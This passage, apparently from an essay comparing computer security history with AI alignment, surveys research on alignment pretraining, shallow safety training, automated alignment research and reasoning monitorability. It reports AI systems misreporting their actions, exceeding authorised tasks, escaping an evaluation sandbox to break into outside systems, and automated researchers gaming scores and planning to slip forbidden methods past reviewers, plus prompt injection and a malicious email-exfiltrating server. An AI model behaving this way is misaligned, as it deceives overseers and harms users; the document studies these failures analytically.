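The July 2026 revision gives some reason to think MCP is still easier to change than the Internet was. The maintainers removed the exchange that had opened every MCP connection, and released updated versions of the four main SDKs on the same day. No one could change BGP this way. MCP has two lead maintainers, appointed for life, who hold final authority over it, and eight companies dominate the foundation. Bucknall and colleagues worry that nobody outside this group can hold it to account, but they concede that concentrated power might help security because a few people can impose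 a change. Those people can also reject a change, as they did with the manifests.

However, developers had been asking for July's largest change because it made busy servers easier to run, so s in the adoption rule was high for each of them. Automatic registration, where the gain from a change was mainly in security, was kept for at least another year. Even the popular change had to accommodate servers already in use. All results must now contain the "resultType" field, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to accept results without it from older servers.

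Bucknall and colleagues suggest remedies based on the three changes that helped HTTPS spread. Developers could offer free, automatic scanning and certification of servers, SDKs could warn users before an agent connects to an uncertified one, and governments or large companies could insist on certification for critical servers. But somebody must first define a secure server, and the specification still lacks many of the necessary features. MCP's official registry does not yet scan servers' source code, which is planned for a later version.

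Certification would also have to be repeated for every update. An unofficial server for the email company Postmark worked properly through 15 versions, then secretly began sending copies of users' emails to an outside server. Better authorisation would not have prevented this, because users had connected to the server they chose.

Some of the weaknesses are in the models rather than the protocol, and many of these have no reliable fix yet. Bucknall and colleagues compare them to human susceptibility to scams, which changes little over time. But developers replace models every few months, and a new model may have weaknesses that its predecessor lacked, or may resist attacks that worked on its predecessor, even if MCP hasn't changed.

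## Alignment trained into a model after it has learned

Developers generally train a replacement model in the same order as the old one, starting with pretraining. In post-training they show it example conversations, teach it which of two replies people prefer, and often score its answers against written rules. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, followed the first steps of this order with openly available data. They trained their models on 550 billion tokens before post-training. They then used example conversations totaling about 4 billion tokens over two passes, less than 1% as much, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies.

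It makes sense to train a model on ordinary text before training it to behave well, since it has to handle language before it can follow an instruction, and ordinary text is much easier to find than examples of good conduct. But when training in good conduct begins, the model has already learned from scams, abuse and stories about treacherous machines.

How much this matters depends on which property a developer wants. One model may be unable to explain how to grow a dangerous virus because its training data didn't cover the subject, while another may know how but refuse to say. We can't infer from either whether the model would hide a failed task from its user, because that depends on the goals it pursues. Filtering harmful text mostly affects knowledge, and much of what developers call safety training teaches refusal. Alignment concerns goals, which are harder to measure than knowledge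 or refusal.

### What "built in" could mean

The simplest way to build alignment into a model is to change its pretraining data. Tice and colleagues did this without having to change anything else about pretraining. They added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and choose well. The documents were written as news stories, research papers and science fiction, and explained why the AI had rejected the bad option.

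Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, changed the training objective instead. Ordinary pretraining raises the probability of every sentence in the data, insults included:

maximise log P(text)

In their most successful method, conditional training, a scoring program puts a marker in front of each sentence that labels it good or bad. The model learns to predict the markers along with the text:

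maximise log P(markers, text)

When people use the model, the software starts it off with the "good" marker. The model has still learned from the bad sentences, but it has also learned that they rarely follow that marker.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a different architecture as well as a different objective. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. If the data contained a false claim, the system should explain why somebody made it, whereas a language model might repeat it. People could use the system for research, or to estimate how likely another AI's planned action was to cause harm and block the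 action if the risk was too high.

The hope is that a system without goals can't have bad ones. However, somebody could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would achieve a goal and taking that action. Training such a system may also be much harder than training a model to predict text. The paper is a research plan and reports no working system, so the experimental evidence on building alignment in comes from changes to data and objectives.

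### Teaching the same thing early or late

Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training on small models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. A classifier scored the models' text for offensiveness from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. They also applied conditional training for 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens to models that had already had ordinary pretraining. Even 1.6 billion tokens, about half as much text as in pretraining, was much less effective than using conditional training from the start. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), adds that scoring the text takes little compute compared with pretraining, and that other methods did better on two tests.

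Avoiding insults is much narrower than having good goals. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied refusal in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web text for harmfulness and rewrote harmful passages to explain the risks. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and then into educational articles about why such requests are wrong. They also inserted a warning tag throughout harmful passages. A model trained this way predicts the tag when its own text becomes harmful, so software can steer it away from harmful text.

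All the models then had ordinary safety training, after which they refused most harmful requests. The difference appeared when Maini and colleagues trained them further on harmless school mathematics. The model with ordinary pretraining then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model with every pretraining change complied with 8.4%. Maini and colleagues describe the rates before the mathematics training as near zero, but they also write that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled, which would mean it started at about 10%.

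| Pretraining text | Harmful requests obeyed after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | about 8% |
| Ordinary web text, with warning tags added only in post-training | about 30% |

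Maini and colleagues compare the last two rows to show that tags work far better in pretraining. But the model in the second-to-last row apparently also had the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, which had already brought the rate down to 20%. A fairer comparison, which still favors early tags but by less, is how much the tags reduced the rate in each case. Early tags cut it from 20% to 8%, a reduction of 60%, and late tags cut it from 38.8% to 30%, a reduction of 23%.

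Starting safety training earlier is not always better, though. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of model and compared introducing the safety material at the beginning, after 20% of pretraining, and after 60%. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were often the safest, and those that started at 20% did best after mathematics training. Starting at the beginning worked best when the software used the warning tags to steer the output, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what they meant. Models that started earlier were trained on more safety material in total, but were not consistently safer.

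Before the switch, these models were trained only on safe text, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could train a model on ordinary web text for the first 60% of pretraining and then repair it.

### Stories about well-behaved machines

Tice and colleagues came closer to measuring goals. They wrote 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer an AI assistant two actions. One of the actions would help the assistant gain resources, avoid being shut down or protect its own values at its developers' expense. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values.

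A 6.9-billion-parameter model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the data reduced this to 31%, while adding the documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%. The documents covered the same situations as the questions, so the model might have learned the answers, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions for which nobody had written documents.

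The advantage persisted after post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents did so 9% of the time. The comparison was uneven, however, because only the extra documents covered deception and power seeking, the subjects of the test questions. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned dangerous or offensive requests from users.

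Another result suggests that what the documents are about matters more than when a model is trained on them. Tice and colleagues took a model that had finished its ordinary pretraining and trained it on one billion more tokens, half of them from the documents. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as much of this material, spread throughout pretraining. A developer could apply this method to an existing model. Starting again would have taken about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, even for a model of this modest size.

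A model pretrained on extra stories about misbehaving AI made bad choices 51% of the time before post-training, but did better than the ordinary model afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen many examples of it.

These questions are all multiple choice and measure which action the model predicts an AI assistant will take. A model that picks the right answer might still act differently when it has tools and a long task. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, although leading developers now use it heavily.

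### Removing knowledge is different

Filtering alone made Maini and colleagues' models worse at refusing, but it works much better for keeping knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about potentially dangerous biology before pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled one of the best of these safeguards, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

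A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its input, for example through a search tool. A safeguard added in post-training helped with this, so it complements filtering. None of the defences withstood further training combined with dangerous information in the input.

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works here because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents. A tendency to comply with harmful requests needs no special facts, so there is no particular set of documents to remove. They tested this explanation on a filtered model from Maini and colleagues, which was only slightly more resistant to further training than an unfiltered one and was more vulnerable to one type of prompt. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore good evidence for keeping knowledge out from the start, but it gives little reason to expect that filtering would also keep out goals.

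The table compares the main results. The biology figures are for a version with lighter filtering, tested on four-choice questions, so guessing would score 25%.

| Study | Parameters | Measure | Ordinary pretraining | Changed pretraining | Loss of capability | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | 124 million | Offensiveness, from 0 to 1 | 0.0141 | 0.0011 | Little or none | Tested for capability only |
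| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Harmful requests obeyed | 38.8% | 8.4% | Little or none | Figures are from after mathematics training |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Correct answers on dangerous biology | 43.6% | 33.9% | None observed outside biology | Resisted up to 10,000 steps |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Misaligned choices | 45% | 9% | 2–4 points on average | 34% against 9% after post-training |

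Some losses were larger than the average in the last row. Scores on two reasoning tests fell by 11 points in the model trained on the documents throughout pretraining. The models trained on them late largely avoided this drop on one of the two tests, but lost 6 points on a test of general knowledge. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

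All four studies used models far smaller than those that companies now sell. None of these companies has published a comparable experiment at full scale, and the largest developers' post-training is more extensive than any the studies tested.

### A few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi, Panda and colleagues, offers an explanation for why training a model on school mathematics can make it more willing to help with something harmful. Safety training often acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. Each token depends on those before it, so once a reply has begun with an apology, even a model without safety training will probably go on to refuse. Safety training can therefore make harmful replies rare by changing only how replies begin.

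The chance of a harmful reply is roughly

P(reply begins by complying) × P(rest is harmful, given that beginning)

Suppose both are 90% before safety training, so that 81% of replies to harmful requests are harmful. If safety training reduces the first to 1% and leaves the second alone, the harmful share falls to 0.9%. If later training on mathematics then raises the first to 40%, the harmful share rises to 36%. If safety training had also reduced the second to 10%, it would rise to only 4%. In this illustrative example, two models could do similarly well on a safety test but very differently after an update.

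Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed a way of fine-tuning that limits how much the first few tokens of a reply can change. Later, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) described a staged form of preference training meant to go deeper, and measured how strongly it suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Across three models, average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard preference training. So at least some of the shallowness comes from how developers have done post-training, and better post-training can reduce it.

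A model may also contain information that its reply is harmful but not reliably act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmfulness inside a model become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, but that they show up mainly when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. Software could insert these tokens at any point in a reply and check for those signs. Similarly, the ASIDE models could distinguish instructions from data but still sometimes followed the wrong text.

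Other evidence is harder to explain by the first few tokens alone. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites research in which ten harmful examples were enough to undo a model's safety training, and in which hidden behaviours planted by researchers survived several kinds of post-training. It also cites a theory that models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining because pretraining used far more data.

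Pretraining can leave differences that ordinary tests miss. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models with two different pretraining schedules both produced almost no misaligned text after fine-tuning on good examples, but prompts designed to bring out the old behaviour still got more of it from one than from the other. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies how training a model to misbehave on one narrow task can make it misbehave on others. In an artificial test, raising the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% increased this spread from 7% to 15% on the hardest task but hardly changed it on the easiest. Tice and colleagues tried and failed to prevent such spread with their documents about well-behaved AI.

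### Ten failures and an automated repair team

Post-training still helps. It made Maini and colleagues' ordinary models refuse most harmful requests, and it reduced misaligned choices in most of Tice and colleagues' models. OpenAI's training against prompt injection, described earlier, cut successful attacks by about two thirds with only a small loss of usefulness. Developers can also repeat post-training whenever they find a problem, so a repair that wears off may still be worth making if it takes little effort.

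Training alignment into a model after it has learned may be getting much easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 invent and test training methods for ten known alignment problems.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
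| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in data |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
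| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five automated researchers worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes to train a small model on one chip. The researchers could not use a stronger model's answers as training data or see the test questions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

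The best methods improved all ten behaviours, including on a test for each that the automated researchers did not know about. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced human researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems, and the automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the automated researchers, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the winning automated method was the best of about 150.

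"Mitigated" also does not mean "solved". Chen and colleagues measure how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method closes:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to 100%. In separate tests on sycophancy, the complete system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap. This is a real improvement, but most of the problem remains.

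A final experiment was closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's alignment training. It made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The repaired model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That is close for so little data. But the score probably overstates how well the repair would work elsewhere, because the early version had already had some alignment training and Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its best attempt.

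The study can't show that automated researchers could fix a failure nobody knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning, where a shallow repair would be most likely to fail. Passing a test for deception is also weaker evidence that a model isn't deceptive if the model can recognise the test.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, describes what could go wrong as AI takes over more of this research. Some of the research depends on judgements that people find hard to check, such as whether a set of results shows that a model is safe. Automated researchers could make systematic mistakes in these judgements without intending to deceive anyone, and humans could miss the mistakes. A company would then release a misaligned model with more confidence than if it had never tried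 to repair the model. Much of this difficulty doesn't arise for the ten failures because each already has a test, but the worst failures may be ones for which nobody has written a test.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in text researchers call a chain of thought. Developers adopted it mainly because it improves the answers. It also lets people see some of what a model is planning, which is very useful for safety, but nobody designed it to be a complete or honest record. A model could reason in ways the text leaves out.

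Chen and colleagues relied on chains of thought to catch cheating. Another model read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the chains of thought, and confirmed cheating in 39. In most of these, the automated researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. One wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others planned how to describe a forbidden method so that a reviewer would approve it, and their code might have looked legitimate without the reasoning. The true number could be higher, since an automated researcher that cheated without writing about it would have been harder to catch. Chen and colleagues note that the automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

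In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does. A company that relies on reading its models' reasoning could therefore lose some protection by upgrading to a new model, even if its monitoring software stays the same. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to be easier to monitor, which would make monitorability a goal of training rather than a lucky by-product. This training has to reward informative reasoning, because rewarding reasoning that merely looks innocent could teach a model to leave out the incriminating parts.

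## Where the computing precedent fits AI and where it breaks

The argument that computing's history is a warning about AI has three premises. The first is that a foundation spreads without some property because its early users can manage without it. The second is that the property becomes harder to add as people and other systems come to depend on the foundation. The third is that alignment is such a property, and that the current paradigm (the way developers now build language models, including the architecture, training objective and data) lacks it. If all three are true, developers should build alignment in soon, before it becomes harder to add.

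TCP/IP and C support the first premise. The second is only partly true. The total cost of a repair is the number of systems that need it times the cost per system. The number of systems grows as a foundation spreads, but the cost per system can fall faster, as it did when Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automatic. Cheaper tools did much less to increase the adoption of signed routes and domain names, because their owners were waiting for one another to act. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

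### The argument at its strongest

Williams-King and colleagues draw six comparisons between cybersecurity and AI safety. In one, they liken safety fine-tuning to the protections that engineers added to Internet routing. Both protections come late. A model can receive far more kinds of input than any set of safety examples covers, so a harmful request in an unusual form may get through. One simple prompt injection worked against OpenAI's best models for 22 months.

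Attacking a language model also takes less work than defending one. Bloggers maintain lists of working attacks, while a defence takes research and retraining and often fails against the next kind of attack. In image recognition, nobody had found a lasting defence against images altered to fool a classifier, even after some 9,000 papers on the problem. In January 2025 Williams-King and colleagues predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers used "more principled defenses", such as systems that must prove an action safe before taking it.

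That prediction has only partly held up. Prompt injection now succeeds much less often against the best models, but no developer can yet rule it out. Williams-King and colleagues also concede that a secure layer on top of an insecure system can work. HTTPS is such a layer over TCP/IP, and CaMeL puts one around a language model.

*Security Mindset*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems professionally since 2000, argues that a system will have any failure that nobody designed it to withstand. The author expects the same to be true of alignment. In the author's experience, the best predictor of how many security flaws an organisation's software had was how strongly its leaders supported and rewarded preventing them. Market pressure did little to prevent flaws. For example, the retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history,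 but its share price soon recovered, because customers and other victims bear much of the cost of a breach.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also argues for building in safety early, because the Internet's flaws became "locked in" once it grew from a defence project into a commercial network. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) draws the same lesson from nuclear reactors, whose early designs relied on added safety devices that could fail, as happened at Chernobyl.

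Other researchers draw a different lesson from security. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) emphasises overlapping defences that engineers keep updating as threats change. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also favours several layers over searching for one extremely dependable technique, but warns that layers can fail together. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of failures will together miss 1% if they are independent, but 10% if they miss the same failures. The four common defences for C had this problem, since none would have stopped Alexandra from becoming an administrator.

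### Seven cases side by side

The table compares the cases on the points that made a repair easy or hard.

| Case | Was a fix known early? | Must old and new work together? | Who pays, and who benefits? | Does partial adoption help? | Who can compel change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Warning in 1982, many proposals since the 1990s | Yes | Each network pays, largely for others' benefit | Somewhat for signed origins, little for signed paths | Nobody, though large carriers can push |
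| Email | Encryption by 1993, sender checks from 2006 | Yes | Senders pay; recipients and impersonated companies benefit | Somewhat | Large mailbox providers |
| Web encryption | Yes, in the mid-1990s | Yes, and browsers handled both | Site owners pay; visitors benefit | Yes, for each site | Browser makers |
| C | Yes, array checks in 1963 | Yes, new code must work with old | The program's owner pays; the owner and users benefit | Yes, for each component | The owner, for its own program |
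| Instructions and data in one text | Only limits on what an agent may do | Hardly | Developers and users lose some tasks; users gain safety | Yes, for each product | Each developer, for its own product |
| Agent protocols | Mostly, for authorisation | Yes | Developers pay; users benefit | Little while the old method still works | Maintainers, for the specification only |
| Alignment | No complete one | Hardly | The developer pays; potentially everyone benefits | Yes, for that developer's models | Each developer, for models it still controls |

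Signed domain names would match web encryption in the third and fourth columns, but partial adoption helps them little and nobody can compel it.

Hardly any network uses path signing, although it works, whereas developers already use alignment training on nearly every model they sell and it only partly works. A company that finds a better alignment method can apply it to its next model without persuading 75,000 other networks, so the adoption rule explains much less about alignment than about the Internet. C is a closer match, because the owner of a C program can act alone and the obstacle is the size and difficulty of the job. The routing comparison still holds for the gaps that late additions leave, and Williams-King and colleagues mainly use it to make that point.

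Companies also have a commercial reason to provide some alignment. Customers will notice an agent that ignores instructions and may buy a different one. They are less likely to notice an agent that misreports what it did, and they may not care about harm to strangers. In the adoption rule, s is therefore high for misbehaviour that customers can see and much lower for the rest.

### New models on an old paradigm

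Internet protocols last for decades, but companies replace AI models within months, and behaviour can change a great deal between versions. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and may try to get around the limits of its assignment. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test itself, but the improvement came much faster than with Internet retrofits such as IPv6, which took 28 years to reach half of users.

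A fix to a protocol usually lasts, but an AI developer has to check every new model again. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. OpenAI shelved it and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later.

The technology underlying a released model outlasts it. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to keep refining the model underlying GPT-6.1 after withdrawing the product. Developers also carry their training methods, software tools and hardware from one model to the next. Most large language models still use the transformer, an architecture published in 2017, and the industry has spent years designing chips and software to run it well.

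How much this matters depends on whether alignment needs a different paradigm. If changes to the training data or post-training are enough, as the early-intervention experiments give some reason to hope, each new model is another chance to include the repair, and frequent replacement gives AI an advantage over the Internet. If alignment needs a new architecture or objective, a developer would have to replace working methods with one that may at first produce weaker models. Bengio's "Scientist AI", for example, is still a research plan and would have to compete with products that improve every few months.

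That would be lock-in with little network effect, caused by the gap in capability between the old paradigm and a new one, which would widen as companies put more money into the old one. Bucknall and colleagues cite research suggesting a further obstacle: people used to the price of an insecure product may refuse to pay extra for a secure one, even if they would have paid the higher price had the insecure product never existed.

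### Withholding a model and recalling one

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. According to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*, Anthropic cancelled the release of Mythos in April because the model was so good at finding software flaws, then released a derivative under tighter restrictions in June.

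*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists greater control over deployment and the possibility of testing in isolation among the ways AI differs from the Internet. A developer can find a flaw before anyone depends on the model, which prevents an installed base from forming around that version. Nobody could have done this with TCP/IP once outsiders were building on it.

Isolation has proved less reliable than that comparison assumes. OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rai reports that another experimental model accessed an Australian health database. So a model can do harm before its developer has decided whether to release it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI later resumed training its most capable models after cutting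 off their internet access.

Withholding a model also depends on its owner's willingness to lose money. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off". GPT-6.1 had become less likely to give up on a task halfway. Customers want that persistence, but OpenAI found it difficult to encourage while keeping the model within its permissions. The company released GPT-6.2 while it was raising money and days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The timing shows how little time a company may feel it has, though it isn't evidence that GPT-6.2 is unsafe. A less cautious company might have released GPT-6.1.

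A developer gives up this control completely if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can then copy the weights and run the model on their own machines, and the developer can't remove those copies. A published model is in one way harder to repair than an old router, since some people will keep the old model because its safeguards are weak or easy to remove, whereas a router's owner usually has no objection to a safer version. Further training can also quickly undo safeguards added after pretraining, so the advice to build protections in early applies much more strongly to published weights than to a model that stays on its developer's servers.

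### A property without an agreed specification

Engineers often knew how to provide the property a computing foundation lacked. Hoare's compiler checked array bounds about nine years before C existed. The rule it enforced fits in one sentence: a program may use position i of an array of length L only if i is at least 0 and less than L. A computer can enforce this rule without any information about the program's purpose.

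No comparable sentence exists for alignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a model that must build a secure chat application without attacking any software. Suppose the model notices a previously unknown flaw in a widely used encryption library and works around it in an unusual way. The model has attacked nothing, but anyone who reads the code may be able to work out where the flaw is. The rule against attacking software does not settle whether the model behaved well, and a rule against revealing flaws might force it to write an insecure application or refuse without explanation.

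Mathematical proof does not remove this difficulty. The *Guaranteed Safe AI* proposal would combine a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI's actions against both. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out that any resulting guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model. Williams-King and colleagues favour this kind of approach because a proven theorem stays true however intelligent the AI is, but they acknowledge that the theorems people care about involve things that are hard to formalise, such as human intentions. Some researchers therefore want an AI to remain uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to ask before it acts.

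This weakens the advice to build alignment in early, because developers cannot yet describe what they would be building in. They might also standardise the wrong thing. OSI's committees wrote complete specifications before anyone had tested them, and MCP's maintainers are still removing a registration method they recommended in 2025.

However, the contrast with security is smaller than the array example suggests. Memory safety has an exact definition, but "a secure computer" does not, and engineers learned what security required mostly from failures. *Security Mindset* describes yearly tests of one organisation's website that found the same flaw each time, because its programmers kept blocking the latest attack instead of changing how the site handled visitors' text. The industry needed many such failures to understand the proper repair, but it could then make some mistakes nearly impossible.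 *Security Mindset* reports lasting solutions of this kind for roughly 80% of web application flaws.

Parts of alignment may become precise in the same way. OpenAI could test whether GPT-6.1 stayed within its authorisation without first defining good values, and Chen and colleagues had tests for all ten failures they described. Developers can build in these narrower properties now. But a model could pass every such test and still be misaligned, just as a program can be memory-safe and still send a customer's money to the wrong account.

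### Whether there is an attacker

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the comparison with computer security altogether. His *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) responds to Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wants alignment researchers to think more like security experts. Pope argues that a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. He expects a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time to keep doing so, because training has no attacker trying to defeat it.

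He accepts that users attack models after release. But he thinks a model can have good values and still act against them on some inputs, as a moral person may under torture. To him, it matters more whether the model tries to avoid such inputs.

Pope also argues that machine learning is more forgiving than security engineering. Researchers can exchange neighbouring layers of a model and lose little performance, whereas reordering the steps of an encryption protocol would probably ruin it. They can also edit a model with arithmetic. The change that fine-tuning makes is

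task vector = weights after fine-tuning − weights before fine-tuning

Adding several of these vectors to the original weights can give a model several skills at once, and subtracting one can weaken a skill. If desirable behaviour works the same way, models could be far easier to repair than C code. The same technique would also help anyone who wants to remove a safeguard from published weights.

Pope's distinction separates two of the AI cases. Computing's experience applies fairly directly to prompt injection, because the attackers adapt. It is a weaker guide to training a model to have good values, which involves no outside attacker.

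But alignment can fail without an attacker. Maini and colleagues found that training their ordinary model on harmless mathematics made it obey harmful requests far more often. Reinforcement learning can also have an effect like an attacker's, because it rewards whatever scores well, including behaviour that exploits a mistake in the scoring. Williams-King and colleagues compare this to a network operator that announces a false route to serve its own interests.

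Pope recognises that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but replies that no such AI exists yet to interfere with current research. That answer was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now that AI systems carry out some alignment research. Chen and colleagues caught some of their systems planning how to get a forbidden method past a reviewer. These were clumsy attempts to score well on a task and showed no sign of a general plot, but they were meant to mislead the people checking the work.

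The figure of 99% is also less reassuring than it sounds. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, because rare failures add up with repeated exposure. Suppose a method works in 99% of training runs and developers use it for 50 models. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one model turns out badly is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

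Frequently replacing models makes repairs easier, but it also means more training runs. Testing can catch some of the bad runs, as it did with GPT-6.1. The rest matter more if one misaligned model could do a lot of damage even among many aligned ones.

### What AI labour could change

The translation of Bun and the work of Chen and colleagues' automated researchers suggest that AI may reduce k, the effort each repair takes, in both computing and AI alignment.

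AI could also make a higher standard affordable. According to Williams-King and colleagues, an average professional program has 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, while one NASA program of 400,000 lines has about 0.01, at a cost of some $30 million a year. That is about four errors in the whole program, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 at the average rate. The cost works out at $75 a line each year, which few companies would pay. If AI could do most of the checking for a hundredth of that, ordinary software might get the scrutiny that only spacecraft and similar systems get now.

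Cheaper labour from AI helps less when a repair depends on agreement. An AI could configure a router to sign routes, but operators would still earn more from unsigned routes because signing costs money. Alignment depends less on agreement, so it might gain more, but the gain is limited by how well success can be measured. Bun had a million checks to pass and each of the ten alignment failures had a test, so AI labour was cheap partly because people had already decided what counted as success. AI also speeds up the building of new models and products, which raises N, and nobody has shown whether N will rise faster than the cost of repairs falls.

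### Many sellers with one design

David Clark, who helped design TCP/IP, thinks AI has an advantage the Internet lacked. In a July 2026 conversation reported in *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI* by Woods (2026), he says AI is not "a tippy market", one that tips towards a single winner. People have to join Facebook to reach their friends there, but one person can use Claude while another uses Gemini. He therefore expects room for competing answers to problems such as how to identify AI agents. The Internet never fully solved the problem of identifying people, as forged email shows.

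The network effect is probably weak for chatbots, because a user gains little from other people choosing the same model. A safer newcomer could therefore win customers one at a time. Agent protocols have a stronger network effect. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is useful only to clients that support MCP, and most of the industry has already settled on it.

Competition among sellers does not guarantee a variety of designs. Many rival companies sold C compilers, but their customers all got a language without memory safety. The leading AI companies likewise mostly add alignment after pretraining, and a weakness in that method could affect every product on the market even if no company has a majority of customers.

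Competition also affects who can compel a repair. If no AI company wins, none will have the power over the others that browser makers had over websites, and governments may have to compel repairs instead. Clark says governments are responding to AI within a few years, rather than the decades they took with the Internet, partly because they know they came to the Internet too late and with too little knowledge. In the 1970s, he says, the Internet's designers were "just twelve dudes in a room", and hardly anyone outside cared what they decided.

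### Failures that leave time for repair

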